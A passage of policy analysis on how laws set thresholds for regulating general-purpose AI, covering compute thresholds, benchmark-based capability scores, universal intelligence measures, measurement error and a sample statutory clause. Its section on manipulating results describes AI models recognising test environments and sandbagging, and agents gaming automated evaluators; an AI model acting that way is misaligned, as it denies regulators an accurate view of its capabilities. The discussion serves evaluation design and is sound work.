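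The Act and the Commission have attached numbers to both phrases. For generality, a recital (part of the Act's explanatory introduction) refers to models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as an indicative threshold for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The two figures roughly agree. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens of training data, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A model above the threshold still isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow range of tasks.

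The threshold for high-impact capabilities is 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, and how many businesses and people use it. One criterion, adaptability to new and distinct tasks, comes close to what Legg and Hutter wanted to measure. The annex has no formula for combining the criteria.

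California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers of these models that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test spares companies that would struggle to pay for compliance, but revenue is not directly related to what a model can do. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

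Few other governments have set a numerical threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules adopted or published by 30 July 2026 in the EU and 19 countries, excluding the United States and China. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something similar, and fifteen of those rely on a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a "capability trigger" and let an authority designate models. However, the study counts compute and parameter thresholds as capability triggers, so neither jurisdiction necessarily measures ability directly.

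Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Prohibitions on use can be enforced only after someone misuses the system, which is the problem the lawyer's post describes.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute is easy to calculate. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,000 processors about a year, and longer in practice because real training runs don't reach the maximum speed. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, whereas a capability test requires a model that already exists. A company that rents out the processors can check the estimate without seeing the model.

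Compute also tracks ability to some extent. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its prediction errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and people rely on them more, which makes failures more harmful. A developer who avoids the threshold by using less compute will usually end up with a weaker model, which partly achieves the rule's purpose.

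Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. Under their proposal, a model that crosses the threshold comes to the regulator's attention and must undergo evaluations, which help determine the safeguards it needs. This limits the cost of including a harmless model, since its developer pays for an evaluation but needn't keep unnecessary safeguards. The proposal is less effective for a dangerous model below the threshold, because there may be nothing to prompt an evaluation.

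### Where compute fails

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) agrees that lawmakers use compute mainly because it identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly. One possible loophole it identifies is using more compute when the model answers questions, which can make up for using less in training. How much extra compute this takes varies between tasks, so a law can't easily convert one kind of compute into the other.

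Improvements made after the main training run cause a similar problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses 1% more compute to make an improvement equivalent to a tenfold increase. The model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold, but its recorded total is 2.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold.

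People also disagree about which compute to count. A recital of the AI Act includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. They argue that the scaling laws describe only pre-training, that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model. The 1% figure reflects practice in 2024, and the argument based on it gets weaker as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training.

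The models above a fixed compute threshold also change over time, in both number and ability. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold per year. At that rate, the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months, so the EU's threshold covers many more models than it once did. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If that amount halved every year, then after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that had needed 10²⁵. But regulators may also have reason to raise the threshold, if they learn that models just above it pose little risk or that it covers too many small companies. Heim and Koessler conclude that the right direction isn't obvious and that regulators should review the threshold as the technology develops.

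### Thresholds for particular dangers

Developers have also written thresholds into their own safety policies, usually one for each kind of danger. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level.

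This kind of threshold tracks a particular risk much better than a count of operations does. A model that proves theorems very well but can't break into computers stays below the threshold, however much compute went into training it. The threshold is less precise than a count, because testers have to judge how many systems are "many" and how well-defended they must be. OpenAI also writes the definition, runs many of the tests and decides whether a model has reached the level, so an outsider can't easily check the result.

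Testing can also establish a capability more easily than it can rule one out. A successful attack proves that the model can carry one out, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Kolmogorov complexity has the same asymmetry, since finding a short program proves that a string is simple, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the string is complex. Developers therefore sometimes assign a model to a capability level without proof that it has reached it. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

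### Rating a model in four domains

The AI Act allows a more direct measure of general ability, because Article 51 calls for evaluating high-impact capabilities with technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, worked with outside experts on how to apply the Act and released six of their studies in October 2025. The studies are meant to inform the Commission's work but don't represent its position.

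Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, try to turn "significant generality" into something measurable. One of them is José Hernández-Orallo, who also helped design the C-test and the anytime test. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and choose four domains:

- attention and search, such as finding the relevant item in a stream of data
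- comprehension and expression, mainly of language
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Planning and acting is on the longer list but not among the four, so the method has much the same gap as the sequence tests in the previous section.

The assessment has six steps.

1. Decide exactly what to test, including any tools the model may use.
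2. Exclude models that can't take instructions for different tasks.
3. Rate every test question by how much it demands in each domain. A language model does this, following detailed written criteria. A word problem might rate 2 for comprehension and 4 for quantitative reasoning.
4. Give the questions to the model and calculate its success rate at each level of demand in each domain. At level 3 in reasoning, for example, leave out any question that demands more than 3 in another domain, so that difficult vocabulary doesn't look like poor reasoning.
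5. Set the model's ability in the domain to the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it gets 80% right at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 15% at level 5, its ability is 4.
6. Combine the ratings into one measure of generality, by averaging them or by counting how many exceed a cutoff.

The recommended set of questions, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), contains over 16,000 items from existing benchmarks. A statistical model can use a new question's demand ratings and a language model's earlier results to estimate how likely the language model is to answer correctly. These estimates rank a random success above a random failure at least 85% of the time.

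Burden and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean with the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise a weak domain more heavily. If a model's ratings are 5, 5, 5 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 4.0, the geometric mean 3.3 and the harmonic mean 2.5. The 15 models they examined had fairly even ratings, so the choice of average made little difference. Their arithmetic means show that the choice of cutoff affected the results much more.

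| Cutoff | Models that qualify as general-purpose |
|---|---|
| 3.0 or 3.5 | 8: GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1, Llama-3.2-90B, Llama-3.1-405B, and versions of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters |
| 4.0 | 4: o1-mini, o1, and the distilled Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters |
| 4.5 | 1: o1 |

Burden and colleagues suggest that a cutoff of 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are truly general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But their own table scores GPT-4o at 3.90, so a law with this cutoff would exempt it. The scores near the cutoff also show that a small model can outscore a much larger one. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and scores 3.73, while a model with 14 billion scores 4.13, helped by training on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

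The meaning of the levels is unsettled too. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating them on people, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 4. The scores in the table don't use this calibration. If they did, a cutoff of 4.0 would be a very demanding interpretation of "competently". The highest levels would be difficult to calibrate, since finding one success at level 5 could take 100,000 people. The researchers would test people on easier questions and extrapolate, or recruit experts for the hard ones.

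Using a language model to rate the questions is inexpensive, and human reviewers checked the method. But a different model might rate the same questions differently, which would shift every tested system's score. The rating model is similar in this respect to the reference machine in the Legg-Hutter measure, and a law would have to specify it along with the written criteria.

It would also have to specify what counts as part of the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic and official definitions and found that definitions of "AI model" were rarer and less developed than those of "AI system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, a model can't be tested by itself, so every capability score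 measures at least a minimal system. The two ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the added components can affect a score. Burden and colleagues recommend testing every model with the same added components, and leave the choice of components to policymakers.

They leave the cutoff to the competent authority, which would also need to revise it as models improve.

### One score from four benchmarks

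In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) address the AI Act's higher threshold. They tested 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

They use principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmark results that captures the most variation between models.

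1. Put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Subtract each column's average and divide by its spread, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its scores vary more.
3. Find the combination of columns along which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, which the researchers interpret as general capability.
4. Convert the result into a formula that anyone can apply to a new model.
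5. Choose a reference model, and use its score as the threshold.

With each result expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The example uses GPT-4o as the reference model. Its results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a score of 0.99 with unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached this threshold. Mistral Large came next with 0.94. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so four more correct answers on it would have put Mistral Large above the threshold.

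The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the results. The score leaves out the other 31%, which includes differences such as strength in mathematics but weakness in programming. The four benchmarks have nearly equal weights once adjusted for scale, between 23% and 26%, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version. It rescales each benchmark from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights that the authority could set itself. This version would be much easier to explain in court, and they expect it to lose very little accuracy.

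Removing one benchmark reversed the order in the ranking of 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models, and removing two reversed up to about 53. Calculating the weights from only three randomly chosen models instead of all 33 also left most of the order intact. These results are good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on fine details of the method, but a legal threshold depends on the few models close to the reference.

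The data contain larger errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. In a real assessment, the token limit alone would have exempted it. The table also lists Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on the hardest MATH problems it includes, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table only as a proof of concept. They mention the problem with DeepSeek-R1, warn that there may be others, and note that they estimated a few missing results.

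A developer could also deliberately cause such a failure. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator prescribe the prompts, settings and number of runs, and forbid training on the test questions. They say the regulator's score should count if it is substantially better than the developer's score with the same methods. They also expect developers to avoid low scores to protect their reputations.

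The proposal would also save money by testing models in stages, which makes evasion easier. A model would first take only MMLU-Pro, and a score below 65% would exempt it from further testing. GPQA-diamond and MATH would follow, with illustrative limits of 40% and 45%. A developer could therefore avoid the duties by lowering the score on one inexpensive test. If the scores were combined, the other results would partly offset the low one.

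The researchers recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and by July 2025 they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic reference models than GPT-4o. The threshold has to change because the Act's definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, much as IQ compares a person with a population. A model can therefore lose its high-impact status when its competitors improve, even though it can do as much harm as before.

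The benchmarks can also become outdated. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed removing a benchmark once the three best models scored within a percentage point of the maximum. They also suggested adding part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Within months of the study's publication, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Verified and said it no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" on a September 2026 page.

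The enforcement authority would choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, because the formula can't determine what level of capability is too high. A group of experts from several fields could oversee the choice of benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows how a single-number scale works when someone keeps updating it. Unlike the principal-components score, it doesn't need a result for every model on every benchmark. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the predicted result is

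1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When C equals D, the predicted result is 50%. Models that have taken overlapping sets of tests link the benchmarks, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have never taken the same test. This also lets Epoch add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate.

The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Epoch puts GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The 17-point difference is not a percentage, and a score of 200 has no special meaning.

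Because the index estimates abilities and difficulties together, new data can change old scores. Suppose a model has taken only one benchmark, with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and got 73% right. The formula gives it an ability of about 150. If results from newer models then raise Epoch's estimate of the benchmark's difficulty to 142, the old model's estimated ability rises to about 152, even though it hasn't answered any more questions.

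Real revisions can be smaller. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in Epoch's article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.7 in a later Epoch table. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the revision equals about ten days of progress. That hardly matters for a graph of long-term trends, but if a statute had set its threshold at 142.5, the revision would have brought o1 under the law.

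A legislature could prevent this by citing one fixed edition of the index. That edition could never include new benchmarks, so the strongest models would eventually get nearly every question right and the regulator would be unable to tell them apart.

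## Could a universal intelligence score be a legal threshold?

No known law uses a universal intelligence score, but the idea of regulating AI with Legg and Hutter's definition is more than a decade old. *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (Lea, 2015), an article in The Conversation, argued that regulators need some definition of AI for tasks as different as policing product advertising and applying the laws of war to automated weapons. Lea suggested they start from "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". He thought regulators could set aside philosophers' disagreements about consciousness, thought and free will for a while, because their immediate concern is AI engineers' products and the risks they pose. Legg and Hutter's definition suited this purpose because a regulator could specify an environment and measure what a system achieves in it.

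Lea also named some obstacles. A computer can only approximate AIXI, and AIXI has no model of itself, although a variant called reflective AIXI might have one. Regulators who test and certify products also need to divide intelligence into abilities such as movement and communication, and a definition of general intelligence may not follow those divisions. The need for separate abilities is a more serious obstacle than the problems with AIXI, because a tester can score a system without building AIXI.

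Lea wanted to separate real AI from "just another programmable box", so the line only had to exclude simple devices. A capability threshold has to separate the strongest systems from those slightly below them, which is much harder. Even the easier task has gone wrong. Casey and Lemley (2020) report in *You Might Be a Robot* that legal definitions of robots and AI have accidentally covered things they were not written for, and that some laws may already treat human readers as robots.

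### The case in five premises

A universal score could avoid some weaknesses of existing thresholds. Training compute misses improvements made after the main training run, and benchmarks saturate. A score based on the Legg-Hutter measure would reflect what a system does, would have no ceiling at human level, and would let testers generate new environments whenever they needed them. A legislature could then choose one number and keep it as technology changed. This argument depends on five premises:

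1. The score tracks the dangers that lawmakers want to control.
2. A statute can fix the reference machine, the weighting and the time limit.
3. Testers can measure the score accurately enough to classify a system.
4. Developers can't easily manipulate the result.
5. Some value of the score is a sensible place for a legal duty to begin.

If the score alone is to trigger the duty, all five have to be true.

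### A dangerous specialist and a harmless generalist

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. The user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. These ratings are subjective and not based on experiments, and other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. But anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, so its developer has little control over who uses it.

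Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. Only a general-purpose model can be classified as posing a systemic risk. ESM3 has more than the billion parameters that the Act mentions as a sign of generality, but under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model should also generate language, apparently meaning human language. The guidelines give models of physical systems as an example of what is not general-purpose. Yet the Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models, in Annex XIII, mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

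Qureshi and colleagues also report that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about ten times the guidelines' threshold for a general-purpose model. That figure is probably for the largest version. With the 771 billion tokens they cite, the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the smallest version (1.4 billion parameters) and 4.5 × 10²³ for the largest (98 billion). If the smaller estimate is right, the version anyone can download also falls below the compute threshold.

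A threshold based on a universal score would be even less likely to cover ESM3. The model completes proteins and has no built-in way to choose actions that earn rewards, so even with an adapter for the two-button game, it would probably do no better than chance. The Legg-Hutter measure does include environments that reward good protein design, but the programs for those environments would be long and slow to run, so the environments would have almost no weight in the score. A cutoff low enough to include ESM3 would also include nearly every simple learning program.

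The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a program learns any simple game quickly but knows nothing about language, chemistry or computer security, and runs on a machine with no network connection. It could get a high universal score and still be much less dangerous than ESM3. The score also doesn't account for where people use a system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that the same ability to classify things matters more in healthcare or criminal justice than in recommending entertainment. Genewein and colleagues note that agents with similar scores can have very different abilities if they specialise in different tasks, so two systems with equal scores may need different rules.

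The best reply is that a general score might warn of dangers nobody has listed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can investigate only the threats they think of. For example, a language model also trained on genomes might find a biological threat that human experts had missed. A system that learns quickly in unfamiliar environments may be able to acquire a dangerous skill that no test covers.

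This is a good reason to measure generality, but regulators would still need tests for particular dangers. Qureshi and colleagues suggest letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whether or not it is general-purpose. They also suggest recognising generality within a specialised field such as protein biology. Either change would make the law depend less on the kind of generality that a universal score measures.

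### Fixing the machine by statute

A legislature could end the argument over which reference machine to use by choosing one. Laws often fix conventions like this. A fixed age of majority, for example, is simple and easy to check, even though people's judgement doesn't suddenly improve on their 18th birthday.

However, changing an age limit only moves a cutoff along a scale that everyone accepts. Raising the age of majority from 18 to 19 affects only 18-year-olds and leaves the order of people by age unchanged. Changing the reference machine or the penalty for computation time can change how AI systems rank against each other, so the choice could decide which of two competing companies has to comply.

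Emissions tests for cars are a closer comparison. A laboratory runs each car through a fixed pattern of speeds, and a pattern with more motorway driving could change which of two cars emits less. Regulators can defend their choice by comparing the pattern with how people actually drive. They have no similar defence for a test made of random programs in a language such as BF, because nobody has shown that success on it predicts what a system can do in the world.

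Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that act in this one, and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. They suggest that one could restrict the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". This would make the test more relevant, but someone would have to decide what interests humans, and companies would have good reason to lobby over that decision.

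Testing in several languages would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of language. Suppose the cutoff is 0.70 and a system scores 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66 in three languages. It exceeds the cutoff in the first two and on average (0.703), but not in the third. If another system scores above 0.90 in all three, the choice among them doesn't change the result. A statute can fix a convention in either case, but the result is much easier to defend for systems far from the cutoff.

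### Measurement error near the cutoff

Suppose a system scores 0.705 on a sample of 18,445 programs, with the same cutoff of 0.70. At that sample size the error is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, so the true score could be anywhere from 0.695 to 0.715. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take about 73,800 programs. If the true score were exactly 0.70, no sample could establish whether the system meets the cutoff. More testing narrows this uncertainty but never removes it, so a statute needs a rule for systems that score too close to the cutoff to classify.

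American courts have faced this problem with human intelligence. The US Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities, and states use IQ scores to help identify them. Florida prevented prisoners who scored above 70 from presenting further evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. In *Hall v. Florida*, the US Supreme Court (2014) rejected the rule. The vote was 5–4, and Justice Kennedy wrote that "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number" (Education Week, 2014). The Court held that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence.

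The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) concerned how to combine several IQ scores. Joseph Smith had five, ranging from 72 to 78, and Alabama's limit was 70. The lowest score had an error range of 69 to 75. Alabama suggested several methods, including the median, the average, the overlap between the error ranges, and the highest score. The court dismissed the case without choosing one, and Justice Sotomayor wrote in a concurring opinion that all the parties agreed the Constitution prescribes no single formula. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner’s life*, the dismissal left in place a ruling that Smith was ineligible for the death penalty.

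A company that has to pay for an unnecessary evaluation loses far less than a wrongly executed prisoner. A legislature could therefore reasonably treat every AI system that might be above the cutoff as if it were. The legislature would still have to specify how to combine scores from different languages or repeated tests, and it should do so before anyone knows which formula favours which company.

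### The system behind the score

A statute also has to specify whether the test applies to the trained model, the model with its tools, or the training method.

The model alone is easiest to identify because its parameters are a fixed set of numbers. But it can't act without supporting software, which can change the score a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Testing a model with its tools is closer to how people use it, but users can add better tools after the test. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of memory flaw. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them with several attempts. A regulator would have to specify a standard set of tools and require a new test when better ones appeared.

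Testing the training method fits the theory best, but testers would learn little about any particular model on the market. They could afford to train thousands of new models only at a small scale, which might not show what the method could do at full size. For a law about products, the model with a standard set of tools seems the most practical thing to test.

### Can developers manipulate the result?

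The questions in a fixed benchmark can end up in a model's training data. A test that draws new programs each time mostly avoids this, although very short programs will recur. But if the generator is published, developers can still train on its output and, as with SeqCoder, raise the score without making the model much more capable at other tasks.

A developer trying to avoid a legal duty wants a low score. The test's random programs, which exchange symbols for rewards, look very different from ordinary work, so a model could easily learn to recognise them and perform badly on them. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on its own.

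One defence against sandbagging is to train the model briefly on similar tasks before the test, to bring out any ability it is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this fails when nobody has suitable training examples, as with superhuman skills or unknown kinds of attack. A generator of random environments can produce any number of examples, each with its own rewards, so sandbagging may be easier to counter in a universal intelligence test than in tests for specific dangers. However, the regulator would need permission to alter a copy of the model, and the extra training might create an ability that the original didn't have.

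If the regulator kept the generator secret, developers couldn't train on it, but they also couldn't estimate their own scores, and a court couldn't examine the test. The regulator could instead publish the generator and keep secret only the random seed, the number that determines which programs the generator draws. Releasing the seed after the test would let anyone reproduce the sample.

Another advantage of random programs is that they have no intended solution, so any way of earning reward inside them is legitimate. But the software that runs the programs and records the rewards can still be attacked. Genewein and colleagues explain that automated evaluators mainly check for behaviour their designers anticipated, and that groups of agents can find ways to score well that an evaluator doesn't detect.

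Heim and Koessler are concerned that publishing capability results might expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition. A single intelligence score would be an obvious way to rank companies, so some developers might try to raise their scores while others tried to stay below the cutoff.

Even without manipulation, a test gives only a lower bound on a system's ability, but a regulator needs an upper bound to exempt the system.

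### Where would the cutoff go?

A continuous scale can have a legal cutoff. Lawmakers can choose a blood alcohol limit for drivers, for example, by looking at how crash risk rises with blood alcohol. Nobody has comparable evidence about universal intelligence scores. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which concern the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds. It argues that developers can still use a capability threshold to decide when to add safety measures. But choosing a number for that purpose requires connecting the capability with a risk.

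Testers could also calibrate the scale on people. An IQ of 70 has a clear meaning because it is two standard deviations below the human average. Testers could give random programs to a large group of people and set the cutoff at the median score. But people did no better than Q-learning in the 2011 experiment, so that cutoff could cover simple software that nobody considers dangerous.

Genewein and colleagues use human ability as an informal reference point. They use "AGI" to mean a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they say explicitly that they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally. Because the score is continuous, they see no need to define exactly where AGI or superintelligence begins. Leaving this undefined is reasonable in a report about how AI might develop, but a statute that used the score as a trigger would need an exact value.

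Human ability also changes as technology and education improve. To set a fixed standard, Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothetical contest in which a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They acknowledge that a benchmark based on this contest would be completely impractical. They add that people might not recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane tasks, and they regard a practical test of general superhuman intelligence as an unsolved problem.

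A cutoff at human level is also risky because models' abilities are uneven. Current models already exceed people in many ways, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. A model could therefore become dangerous in one field while its overall score is still below the human average.

A regulator might set the cutoff well below the dangerous level to allow time to respond. Suppose danger begins at 0.80, the cutoff is 0.70, and developers test their best systems every six months. The warning is certain to come in time only if scores rise by less than 0.10 between tests. Barnett and Thiergart caution that the gap between a warning sign and a dangerous ability may be smaller than evaluators expect, and that both may appear at the same time.

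Researchers could look for a better-supported cutoff by testing many systems on both random environments and specific dangerous tasks. If few systems below 0.65 could do the dangerous tasks and most above it could, that cutoff would have some justification. The C-test ONE results suggest that an algorithmic test can track ordinary benchmarks, but that study didn't measure danger. Also, few models are near the frontier, and many of them have similar designs, so the evidence might not apply to a new kind of system.

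### Three possible roles

A universal score could have a place in regulation without deciding by itself who has legal duties.

| Role | What it requires | What happens if the score misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Sole legal trigger | All five premises | A dangerous system escapes the duties, or a harmless one has to meet them |
| One piece of evidence | The score adds something to other tests | Regulators can correct the mistake with other evidence |
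| Guide for designing tests | The theory identifies features that a good test needs | Designers may build a poor test, but no duty follows directly |

The case for using a universal intelligence score as the only legal trigger is weak at present. The score would miss specialized models such as ESM3, and nobody can yet justify a particular cutoff. Better sampling would not solve either problem.

As one piece of evidence, the score would be most useful when it disagreed with other results. If a model did poorly on standard benchmarks but learned new environments unusually fast, a regulator would have reason to look for abilities that earlier tests had missed. If the score always agreed with Epoch's index, it would hardly be worth paying for. Testers could also report separate results for environments that require a long memory, exploration or patience, which would partly meet Lea's demand for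 separate abilities. Barnett and Thiergart, who oppose relying on evaluations to guarantee safety, still think that evaluations can give policy debates shared reference points.

EU law could accommodate such a score. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the Commission may amend the AI Act's compute threshold and adopt benchmarks and indicators that also trigger a presumption of systemic risk. If the Commission used a universal intelligence score this way, the score would be close to a trigger in its own right. It would be safer to weigh the score alongside the other criteria in Annex XIII.

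The theory already gives test designers reasons to include actions and exploration, to state how much each task counts, and to avoid a ceiling at human level. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. They suggest having an AI system develop a small set of tests that separates other agents as clearly as possible. They also consider open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though these give slow and noisy results.

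### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration, not a proposal, and its numbers are invented. Under it, a high score leads to further evaluation, and other evidence can change the outcome. The schedules would contain technical details.

1. **System.** The provider shall submit the trained model with its instructions and the standard tools in Schedule A. The system shall begin each environment without any memory of earlier ones.
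2. **Reference machine.** Each environment is a program in version 1.0 of the language in Schedule B, which has nine instructions and an end symbol.
3. **Weighting.** The agency shall draw programs one symbol at a time, with equal probability for all ten symbols, until the end symbol appears. It shall discard any program that lacks an instruction to read or to write. For half of the remaining programs, which it selects at random, it shall replace each reward *r* with 1 − *r*.
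4. **Environment's time limit.** If a program stops early or takes more than 1,000 steps to respond, the agency shall end it and give a reward of 1/2 for that cycle and every later one.
5. **Interaction.** Each environment lasts 1,000 cycles. There are five possible actions, five observations, and five rewards spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The agency shall present them through the interface in Schedule C.
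6. **System's computing budget.** The system may use up to 10¹⁶ operations per action. If it exceeds this limit, the agency shall choose an action at random.
7. **Preparation.** The agency may train a copy of the system on 1,000 practice environments and test that copy.
8. **Score.** The agency shall test the system on 20,000 programs and publish the random seed afterwards. The score is the average reward per cycle, with a margin of error of 0.01 at 95% confidence.
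9. **Cutoff.** If the score plus the margin of error is at least 0.70, the provider shall complete the evaluations in Schedule D before release.
10. **Other evidence.** The agency may require the same evaluations for a lower-scoring system if it has evidence of a dangerous capability listed in Schedule D. A provider may present evidence that a high score misrepresents its system.
11. **Retesting and review.** The provider shall request a new test after any substantial change to the model or its tools. The agency shall review the numbers and schedules every year, and retest a set of older systems whenever it changes them.

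The main test would take 20 million actions. At one second per action, one copy of the system would take about 231 days, and 100 copies working in parallel would take a little over two days. At one cent per action, the test would cost $200,000. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small one might not, so the agency might first use training compute to decide which systems to test.

Several of the test's technical settings would affect who has to comply. With only 1,000 cycles, a system that learns slowly but eventually does very well could fall below the cutoff, just as MC-AIXI lost its lead on AIQ in shorter trials. A larger computing budget could bring other systems above the cutoff.

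The cutoff of 0.70 might be higher than any system could score. In many random programs, the agent's actions have no effect on the rewards. The clause reverses the rewards in half of the programs, so every agent can expect an average reward of 1/2 from the programs it can't affect. If those programs make up 70% of the weight, even a system that earned the full reward everywhere else would score only 0.65. The agency would therefore have to test a wide range of systems before the legislature could choose a sensible cutoff.

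ESM3 would probably score about 0.50 and face no duties under the cutoff. The agency could still require an evaluation under item 10, but only if Schedule D listed dangerous uses of protein design.
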